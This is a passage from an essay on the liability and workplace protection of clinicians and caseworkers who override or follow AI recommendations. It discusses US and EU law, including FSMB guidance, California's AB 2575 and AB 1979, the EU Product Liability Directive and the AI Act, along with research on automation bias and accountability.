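A medical board can revoke a physician's licence even if no court has found the physician liable. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents 71 American boards that license and discipline physicians, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), tells physicians who depart from AI advice to document their rationale and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly. Physicians who follow the advice should also be prepared to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

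That last point goes further than negligence law, which requires an injury. On FSMB's view, a board could criticise a physician who blindly accepted a recommendation even if no patient was harmed.

FSMB asks for slightly more documentation from a physician who rejects an AI recommendation than from one who follows it. Both should record how they used the AI output, but only the physician who rejects it is asked to put the rationale in writing. FSMB also suggests that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the recommendation would not have met the standard of care. This seems too strict. Two treatments can both be acceptable, and a physician might choose the one the software ranked second because the patient dreads the side effects of the first.

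FSMB also expects physicians to offer a reasonable interpretation of how an opaque tool reached its output. For a bleed detector that gives no reasons, this could be guesswork. The radiologist can explain much better why the spot looks like calcium, and a note such as "same fleck on the scan from two years ago" takes a few seconds to write. In court, the note is also stronger evidence than a later recollection, because the radiologist wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

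The guidance is not binding, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. Still, a physician who ignored it would have to explain why to the kind of board whose representatives wrote it.

### Making the employer or the developer pay

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. American hospitals usually employ their nurses, but many of their physicians are independent contractors. A hospital may avoid liability for those physicians' negligence, unless it presented them as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

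Vicarious liability lets a patient collect from the hospital, but only if the patient proves that the nurse or physician was negligent. A patient who seeks compensation this way therefore has a reason to attack that person's decision, even if the patient thinks the hospital's staffing was the real problem.

The alternative is to accuse the hospital of its own negligence, such as buying a poor detector or never checking how it performed. Courts have given little guidance. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeals court considered whether a hospital should have investigated the safety of the jaw implants its surgeons used. The judges refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a defective design, but left open whether it had a duty to investigate. They worried that a hospital would duplicate the federal regulator's work with far less data. That worry seems weaker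 for a bleed detector, because the hospital already has the scans and often learns the outcomes, and no regulator can tell it how the software performs on its own patients.

Iong describes a stricter proposal, under which a hospital could never delegate its duty of safe care to a machine and would be liable for software much as it is for its staff. Iong notes that this might lead hospitals to avoid useful systems, and would still hold the treating physician primarily liable for decisions made with software that only assists. Holding the physician liable keeps a human accountable, but it also makes the physician answer for conditions the hospital chose, unless the patient can bring a separate claim against the hospital.

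A patient can sue a manufacturer over a defective design, a fault in production or an inadequate warning, often without proving that anyone was careless. American courts have been reluctant to apply this product liability law to clinical software, which they have tended to treat as a service that advises a physician, who then decides. The physician's power to override the software therefore helps the developer in court, even if physicians hardly ever use it.

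Some developers have further protection because the US Supreme Court, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most medical AI has reached the market through a less strict process that generally doesn't give this protection. Medical Economics notes that contracts between hospitals and vendors can also shift liability long before anyone sues. Such a contract can decide whether the developer will reimburse the hospital, and a radiologist may never have seen it.

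### Blaming the person who failed to override

Suppose the detector flags a bleed that isn't there, the radiologist accepts the flag, and needless treatment harms the patient. The patient sues the developer, who replies that the radiologist should have caught the mistake and that this failure, not the software, caused the harm.

An *intervening cause* is an event that comes between the defendant's mistake and the injury. It becomes a *superseding cause*, which frees the defendant from liability, only if it was so extraordinary that it would be unfair to hold the defendant responsible for what followed. Someone else's ordinary carelessness usually isn't enough if the defendant should have expected it.

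A developer would struggle to show that trust in its product was extraordinary. It sold the detector so that people would use the flags, and it can tell from decades of research on automation bias that some of them will trust the flags too readily. The defence would be stronger if the radiologist knew that the flag was false and signed the report anyway.

A court can divide damages among the parties at fault, so whether the radiologist's failure is a superseding cause affects how much each party owes. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the radiologist, 20% on the hospital and 30% on the developer. If each pays in proportion, the developer owes $300,000. If the radiologist's failure is a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing, and the other two split the full loss in the same ratio as before. The radiologist's share then rises from $500,000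 to about $714,000, and the hospital's from $200,000 to about $286,000.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Because it covers users of AI as well as developers, a radiologist who accepted a false flag can't use that defense.

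Lawmakers passed the rule even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used that excuse successfully. It gave one example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

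Industry groups objected to the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, feared that it would amount to strict liability because companies could no longer argue about foreseeability or the user's mistakes. The final text addresses most of this objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule also covers only systems that "infer" how to produce an output, under the definition quoted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A bleed detector surely qualifies, but a bail score that adds up points by a fixed formula might not.

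A developer in California can't blame the machine, but it can still blame the operator who failed to correct it. A later bill, AB 2575, would stop defendants from pleading a health worker's failure to override the machine as a superseding cause, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). Under that draft, a jury could still assign the worker a share of the fault.

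### How little the courts have decided

In 2019 there was essentially no case law on liability for medical AI, and it is still hard to find a decided case anywhere whose outcome depended on an operator's override. The best-known American judgment on algorithmic advice, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a judge who considered a risk score at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to disagree with a score when they should, but the case did not involve such a disagreement.

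Settlements partly explain why the law reports contain so little about overrides. A claim over a missed bleed is also the same kind of legal claim whether or not an algorithm flagged the bleed, and the flag is only a piece of evidence. American juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so even if an override decided a trial, the law reports might not show it. Much of what lawyers tell operators about their risk is therefore inferred from older cases about drugs, implants and human colleagues. Those inferences may be good, but they are not settled law.

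### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has tried to make developers easier to hold liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

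Proving a defect can be hard when the developer holds the evidence, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court can also presume a defect in some circumstances, for example if the developer withholds that evidence, and the developer then has to rebut the presumption. Under Article 13, if a defect and another person's mistake, such as failing to override the recommendation, together caused the damage, the developer still owes the patient the full amount. In the $1 million example, the patient could claim all of it from the developer, although national law may let the developer recover part from the other person.

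A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A wrong flag therefore doesn't automatically make a detector defective, for example when its maker has disclosed that a fifth of its flags are false.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't compensate someone merely for being refused a loan or a welfare payment. It therefore helps the patient in these examples far more than the claimant whose payslips the software never received.

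The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. (The law firm Matheson's summary says "on or after" that date.) Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, counted ten countries with published drafts in June 2026, and only Hungary had adopted its law. The drafts differ in places, although the directive is supposed to produce the same rules in every member state. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared, but its government said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

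A detector that a hospital already has will mostly stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial update after the deadline may bring it under the new rules, so two hospitals with what looks like the same software could be subject to different rules.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Operators lost relatively little by the withdrawal, because most overrides would have remained under ordinary national negligence law anyway. The proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human decision where the AI had only given information or advice, on the ground that such harm can be traced to the human, which is a version of the last-word argument.

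### A legal power to disregard the output

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they do harm. For the uses it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is the important one for someone like the nurse who needed a doctor's permission. An employer who makes someone responsible for oversight but forbids them to act alone would have trouble showing that it had complied.

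*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as deciding on welfare benefits or creditworthiness. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the US, the Right to Override Act would give clinicians a comparable power, but it is only a bill.

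Both articles could help an operator in court, although neither makes the operator immune from liability for a bad override or specifies when to override. If the screen made it nearly impossible to reject a flag, the developer may have breached a mandatory safety requirement, and under the new product rules such a breach can lead a court to presume that the software was defective. No court has yet had the chance to connect the two laws in this way.

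Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid the article just by having an employee sign each decision, and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the result.

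In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

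The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The judgment moves legal duties from the person who signs the decision to the organisation that builds the score. It also gives override data a new use as evidence of how strongly a decision draws on a recommendation, although the judges set no threshold for this. An override rate as low as the Polish job counsellors' might suggest that the software was making the decisions, but it would not prove it. A lender could also try to escape Article 22 by encouraging a few overrides for show, and a court that only counted overrides would miss this.

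### Whether requiring a human makes things worse

Ben Green objects to this way of making law. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and finds two faults with them. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Second, the policies do harm by giving false assurance. An agency that wants a dubious tool can answer its critics by pointing out that a human may always override it. When the frontline worker overseeing the tool then fails to catch its errors, that worker gets the blame instead of the officials who chose it.

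Part of this is open to challenge, because the child-protection workers in Allegheny County and in the randomised trial showed that people can oversee some systems well. But they had information of their own, so their success is a better reason to require evidence about each arrangement than to trust oversight in general.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that it supplements human oversight with duties on developers, who must test their systems, control the quality of their data and keep records whether or not anyone is watching the output. Green's criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, because real human involvement can exempt a decision from that rule. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this exemption but doesn't remove it.

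Another reply is that removing the human would be worse. A claimant with payslips that disprove a debt needs someone who can look at them and cancel it. Green doesn't deny this or ask for full automation. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the system. The public could then review the agency's case. This would take time and money, and a small welfare office could hardly run a trial for every tool. It could rely on trials elsewhere if the staff, information and workload were similar. Otherwise, it would have a reason to delay adopting the tool.

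Whether blame moves to the operator also depends on the liability rules that apply alongside an oversight law. Europe's product liability rules stop a developer from paying an injured patient less because a radiologist failed to override the system's recommendation. They give no similar protection to someone who loses a benefit or a loan, and Green was writing about government decisions of that kind.

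## Whether employers should be barred from punishing an override

Making a developer compensate the patient does not protect a nurse whose manager disciplines her for dismissing an alert. American lawmakers have tried to protect such nurses directly, with a federal bill in October 2025 and a California bill in 2026, but neither is law. The dispute is over what an employer may do after a wrong override and who should judge whether the clinician was careful, since hardly anyone defends punishing a clinician for a correct one.

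### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate bill would require employers to let health professionals make a timely decision contrary to the output of clinical decision software whenever they judge, within their scope of practice, that this is appropriate for the patient or required by law. Employers could not take "adverse employment action" against them for such a decision. That term covers dismissal, demotion, a bad appraisal, a harder schedule, a lost training place and a retaliatory investigation.

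The protection extends beyond hospital employees to physicians who only have admitting privileges and to licensed staff who decide coverage for a health plan. It would probably cover care coordinators like those at naviHealth. But it applies only to people who override, so it would not cover a nurse whose employer punishes her for following a bad recommendation.

The protection depends on the professional's judgement at the time, so a bad outcome doesn't remove it. That is fair to someone who checked carefully and was unlucky. However, the bill doesn't explicitly require the judgement to be reasonable. A nurse who sincerely but carelessly decided that an alert was false seems to be covered too, unless her employer can show it disciplined her for something other than the override, such as skipping an examination. The bill does not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim, so a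 nurse could keep her job after an override and still lose a lawsuit over it.

Employers would also have to prohibit the sharing of override data about a particular professional, or about a group small enough for someone to work out who is in it. Two exceptions would let employers tell patients about decisions in their own care and allow disclosure in civil, criminal or administrative cases about malpractice, negligence or lawbreaking. Employers could still review how well the software performs.

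The bill doesn't say whether "sharing" includes sending a nurse's figures to her own supervisor. If sharing does include this, the bill would make individual adherence targets very hard to run. It would also stop a good supervisor from learning that one nurse dismisses every alert within two seconds. It seems wrong to keep the figures from a supervisor who could use them for training when a patient's lawyer could still obtain them to assign blame.

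Any employer using such software would have to set up a committee on it, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least quarterly, advise on policy and report problems. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but would not have to adopt them, and the committee would have no say in individual disciplinary cases.

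The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each act of retaliation, and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue. If a nurse lost $60,000 in pay after an unlawful dismissal, a court could award her up to three times that, or $180,000, plus between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages and her legal fees. The court could also reinstate her while the case continued. Her employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep her out of court.

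Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### How California's bill changed

California got further with AB 2575, which Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026. On 17 April, committee members of the state board that licenses therapists and clinical social workers discussed whether an early version of the bill's ban on retaliation went too far (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They feared it would free employees of any professional accountability and put all of it on the employer.

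Lawmakers then narrowed the ban, which from 23 April covered only retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override of, or reliance on, the software's output. In the same round of amendments, they made clear that workers must still meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and exercise independent judgement. The version of 18 June, in the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), keeps both provisions. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

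AB 2575 addressed both parts of Ortega's "double bind", blame for relying on a recommendation and punishment for overriding it. A separate clause denied the superseding-cause defence to developers and to hospitals that selected or deployed a system. But the bill protected fewer people than the federal one because it covered only workers "providing direct patient care", which would leave out insurance reviewers and perhaps a radiologist who reads scans from another city.

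### What nurses and hospitals argued

The nurses' unions argued from nurses' professional duty to advocate for their patients, which is a better argument than the general claim that people should control machines. The duty includes alerting doctors and the hospital to anything nurses believe would harm a patient. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would protect nurses' role as advocates. If she is right about the duty, a hospital that punishes a nurse for a well-founded override is punishing her for something her licence requires. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients", but nurses who fear for their jobs are less able to protect patients.

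The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a staff analysis for a vote on the bill, describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own, 76% to 78% with the help of a good model, and only 62% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. This is a good reason to want clinicians to reject bad advice, but it is weaker support for a ban on retaliation, because the participants followed the bad advice even though no employer was threatening them.

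Opponents included hospitals, insurers and technology companies, but also the California Medical Association and the California Radiological Society, whose members often have to decide whether to override software. Physicians who run a practice would have been employers under the bill. The opponents' letter to the state Senate, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), argued that the bill would let staff ignore potentially life-saving information "without review or supervision". It said a hospital that responded to a harmful override with peer review or discipline would risk liability, so it would have no way to correct the clinician.

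The bill left the duty to meet the standard of care in place, so its wording doesn't support the claim that hospitals could do nothing. But the hospitals had reason to expect disputes. A nurse who received a warning after a harmful override could complain that the override was the only reason for it, and the hospital would have to defend itself even if it won. Some managers would avoid the trouble by leaving a poor decision-maker alone, which would put later patients at risk.

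Most of the evidence that employers punish overrides comes from staff and unions, which also weakens the case for the bill. If punishment is rare, the ban would protect few people while inviting many complaints. One reply is that an employer who never punishes overrides would lose little under the ban, though it would still have to answer any complaints.

Much of the opposition concerned another part of the bill, which would have required hospitals to tell staff about every decision-support system in use, including how each one worked and how its developer had validated it. The University of California estimated its own costs at about $30 million a year, mainly for getting this information from vendors. The Labor Commissioner's office first expected to spend more than $300,000 a year on enforcing the ban on retaliation, but by the end of July its estimate for the bill was $3 million to $7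 million. Lawmakers could have dropped the disclosure rules and kept the ban.

Ortega offered further concessions in August. Her planned amendments would have made clear that employers could still discipline staff for reasons other than an override, and would have let developers point to reasonable precautions they had taken. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

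Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new legislation, gives two reasons from the governor's veto message. First, he considered the "solely based on" test impractical as a standard of evidence. The word "solely" had narrowed the ban in April. Second, he thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge whether care had met clinical standards. He also praised the bill's aims and urged the Legislature to try again.

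### Three overrides, one of them harmful

Suppose a nurse dismisses three sepsis alerts in a month. The first two patients are fine, but the third goes into septic shock. The hospital suspends her for a week without pay. Whether AB 2575 would have protected her depends on why the hospital suspended her.

| The hospital's reason for suspending her | Is it "based solely on" her overrides? |
|---|---|
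| She dismissed three alerts | Yes, so the bill forbids the suspension |
| She dismissed the third alert without examining the patient | No, because failing to examine a patient is a separate fault |
| She dismissed three alerts and was late for work twice | No, if "solely" has its ordinary meaning |
| She examined the third patient properly, but the patient came to harm | Unclear, because the hospital will call the harm a second reason |

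The first two answers are sensible, but the third makes the protection easy to avoid. A hospital might normally just speak informally to a nurse about two late arrivals. But if it adds them to the suspension letter, the overrides are no longer the only reason for the suspension.

The fourth case matters most to a careful nurse, because in it she does everything anyone could ask and is still wrong. If harm to the patient counts as a separate reason for punishing her, the bill would protect her only when nothing had gone wrong, which is when she needs protection least. The proviso about the standard of care suggests a better reading, in which the hospital may punish poor care but not a bad result. But someone then has to decide whether her examination was good enough, which is a medical question. The governor's two objections are therefore closely connected, because the word "solely" requires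 the Labor Commissioner to separate the override from the quality of the care, which the Commissioner isn't qualified to judge.

The nurse's record wouldn't settle it either. Even if careful nurses are wrong in only one override out of ten, about 27% of them will make at least one mistake in their first three overrides.

California already uses a more workable test in its general whistleblower law. The worker has to show that the protected conduct contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway. The Right to Override Act borrows a similar test from a federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers, at least for complaints to the Department of Labor. This test would deal well with the late arrivals, because the hospital would have to show that it suspends people for being late twice.

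That test is harder on the hospital in the second case. The nurse skipped the examination and dismissed the alert in the same minute, so the override will nearly always look like a contributing factor. The hospital would need strong evidence that it punished only the missing examination. The coalition's fear that employers couldn't correct bad overrides is therefore a stronger objection to the federal bill than to the California bill it was fighting.

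A hospital could meet that burden by showing how it treats the same fault when no override is involved. Suppose six other nurses each failed to examine a patient who turned out to have sepsis, after the software gave no alert. If the hospital suspended all six, it can show that it punishes missed examinations. If it only sent them for retraining, the alert seems to explain why it treated this nurse more harshly. The comparison is imperfect because an alert is a reason to examine the patient, so ignoring it makes the omission somewhat worse. But a labour official can make the comparison from personnel records, without first deciding what good sepsis care requires.

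This would not resolve cases where the hospital and the nurse disagree about whether she examined the patient properly, because the official would need a clinical opinion. The Legislature could let the Commissioner obtain one from the nursing board or an independent nurse. That would answer the governor's second objection while keeping the ban.

### What California passed instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, another bill that the California Nurses Association had sponsored. The April version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A later analysis by the board shows that the requirement was milder by July, and the final law kept that wording. The hospital lobby, which opposed AB 2575 to the end, was neutral on the amended AB 1979,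 according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

From 1 January 2027, California law will require hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. It will also bar them from using AI to perform clinical work that requires a licence. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that physicians who break the law answer to their medical board, and that licensing boards can seek an injunction when AI does work reserved for licensed people. Neither Sheppard's article nor Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* lists any protection against retaliation among the law's provisions.

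So the law preserves a nurse's ability to disagree but gives her no direct remedy if her employer punishes her for it. Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) draws the same contrast between the two bills. A hospital that suspended every nurse who dismissed an alert would have trouble claiming it had taken reasonable steps to preserve their independence. But one suspension might not be enough to show that the hospital had broken the law, and the nurse would depend on a regulator to look into it.

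She may get some help from SB 947, which Newsom also signed. From July 2027, a California employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital whose software scored nurses on how often they followed alerts couldn't suspend a nurse just for a low score. But a critical review from her supervisor could supply the other evidence, so a supervisor who disliked overrides could still punish her for them.

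Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for. The two that failed would have protected health workers.

### Whistleblower laws and union contracts

Existing laws protect staff who object to a system better than staff who override its recommendations. California's Health and Safety Code forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. If a hospital knew about a complaint and punishes the person who made it within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation until the hospital shows otherwise. The law doesn't limit legitimate peer review. A nurse can claim protection from retaliation if she reports that the sepsis alert misreads the blood counts of leukaemia patients. If she dismisses the alert without reporting the problem, she would have to argue that her override was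 itself a kind of report.

California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. That could cover a nurse who refused to give a drug without the legally required order, even if software had recommended the drug. The law wouldn't protect most employees who override a recommendation, because following a doubtful recommendation is usually unwise rather than illegal.

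An American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason that the law or a contract doesn't forbid. California courts make an exception for dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy. AB 2575 declared that it was "the public policy of the State of California" for clinicians to be free to use their professional judgement, which might have let a dismissed nurse sue as well as complain to the Commissioner. She may be able to make a similar argument under AB 1979, but no court has tested it because the law doesn't take effect until 2027.

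A union contract can protect employees who override software even if it never mentions software. Most American union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause", and an arbitrator usually decides whether the employer had it. Arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly before acting, whether it treated others the same way and whether the penalty fitted the offence. In the example, the hospital would have to explain why it suspended an employee for dismissing an alert if it had retrained employees who missed sepsis when there was no alert. Both sides could call clinical witnesses, and nobody would have to decide whether the override was the sole reason for the suspension.

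A contract could also expressly bar discipline for any override that met the standard of care. The union could then enforce that term without waiting for a legislature to agree on a definition. The Right to Override Act would leave such terms in force. But most American nurses don't belong to a union, and without such a contract their employers don't have to show just cause.

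## What organisations can do to make disagreement safe

A union contract or a ban on retaliation helps a nurse only after her employer has punished her. A hospital can also arrange the work so that nurses aren't punished for reasonable overrides, without waiting for legislation.

It first has to decide what "safe" means, because the word could also describe a workplace where nobody ever questions an override. Disagreement is *safe* in an organisation that meets two conditions:

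1. A person who overrides a recommendation for good reasons fares no worse than one who follows it for equally good reasons.
2. The organisation still corrects careless decisions of either kind.

How a person "fares" includes their pay, appraisal, discipline and the effort the decision takes, whether the decision turns out right or wrong. Whether their reasons were good depends on the evidence they had when deciding, including the recommendation, and on what they could have found out in the time available.

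A target for staying close to the software's predictions violates the first condition, and immunity for every override violates the second. No employer can fully meet the first condition, because employers don't control what jurors think or how much someone regrets a mistake, but they do control most of what happens from when a case arrives until it is reviewed.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

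A welfare office that makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year with the help of software could hide the software's recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional answer. Caseworkers would then have to look at the evidence themselves, and the office would learn how often they disagree with the software. For example, their first answers might differ from the recommendation in 1,000 cases, and they might override it in 400 of them and give way in the other 600. Without the first answers, the office would see only an override rate of 4%.

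The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people make their own judgement before seeing an algorithm's recommendation when the task isn't urgent. The paper cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In Michael Bernstein's mock-jury research, jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to misread scans they had read correctly without it.

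Those findings show that a suggestion can displace a correct judgement, but not that writing the judgement down first would protect it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) comes closer to testing this. It compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

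If a first answer takes two extra minutes, the office will spend about 333 more hours a year. Bernstein thinks each radiology practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the reduction in its legal risk. A bleed detector that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue has to run before anyone gives a first opinion, but the radiologist who later opens the scan could still read it before seeing the flag.

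A hurried caseworker can defeat the practice by always entering the most common answer, and a conscientious one may stick with their first answer because changing it looks like admitting a mistake. The office should therefore treat first answers as provisional and never hold a change of mind against anyone.

### Authority and time to override

A person's first judgement achieves little if they can't act on it. Overriding a recommendation should take no more steps than following it, and any rule that requires a second opinion should apply whether the person follows the recommendation or overrides it. If a delay could harm a patient, a nurse should be able to act at once and discuss the decision with the doctor afterwards.

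Formal authority to override a recommendation may not be enough if managers discourage staff from using it. The Polish job counsellors could legally change a profile, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A national ministry that wants counsellors to use their judgement also has to reassure these managers that it will review a centre's overrides before treating a high number as a problem.

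Time is easier to check, because anyone can calculate it before the software goes live. A caseworker with 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If eight of them need a 15-minute look at payslips, that takes two hours and leaves five minutes for each of the other 72. If five minutes is too little, the office has to lower the caseload and give up some of the savings it bought the software for.

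People with real authority may still use it badly. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first measured how hard about 500 people worked on a task and how trustworthy they were in a game. They then trained two systems on these data. One aimed only at accuracy and favoured men and Germans. The other aimed to be fair with respect to gender and nationality.

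In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, some with a recommendation and some without. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, 55% of the time according to an earlier summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. The discriminatory system shifted their choices against women and Italians. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices, partly because they overrode recommendations that didn't fit those prejudices.

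In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Some said they would follow a company's biased instructions even if they noticed the bias. The interviewees were volunteers, and several participants objected that the experiment had left out information they would normally use. Even so, the main result is a serious problem for the view that permission to override is enough, because people may override a recommendation out of prejudice rather than conscience.

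### Asking for reasons both ways

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that people explain their overrides and that someone check the explanations for bias. But if only overrides need an explanation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, as it did in Poland.

If an organisation records first answers, it is fairer to ask for a reason whenever the first answer and the recommendation differ, whatever the person finally decides. The welfare office would then collect 1,000 short notes a year, 600 of them from people who changed their answer to follow the software. At a minute each, the notes would take less than 17 hours to write. Good reasons include "The software is usually right about cases like this, and I have nothing it lacks" for following the recommendation, and "The payslips show she had no income after June" for overriding it. The office should also ask for reasons in a random sample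 of the 9,000 cases where the first answer matched the recommendation, since both could be wrong.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that having to explain a decision encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under special conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. Their audience should be well informed, entitled to ask, and interested in accuracy and in how they reached the decision. They also shouldn't know which answer the audience prefers, because they tend to give it if they do. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability have no beneficial effect on judgement. He added that people shouldn't feel under pressure to defend what they said earlier, which is another reason to keep first answers provisional.

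Experiments on accountability and automated aids have had mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation-related errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable.

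Professionals may respond to accountability differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. An employer can demand an explanation much more easily than it can make people feel accountable.

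Organisations also have to choose what to hold people accountable for. *Process accountability* means explaining how one decided, and *outcome accountability* means answering for the result. Process accountability seems to make disagreement safer, because it protects someone who decided carefully but was unlucky. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most laboratory studies favour it. However, participants in those studies usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators preferred, whereas employees generally do. Patil and colleagues warn that people can then follow the accepted procedure as a ritual and use it to excuse poor results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that the advantage of process accountability in simple tasks didn't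 extend to complex ones.

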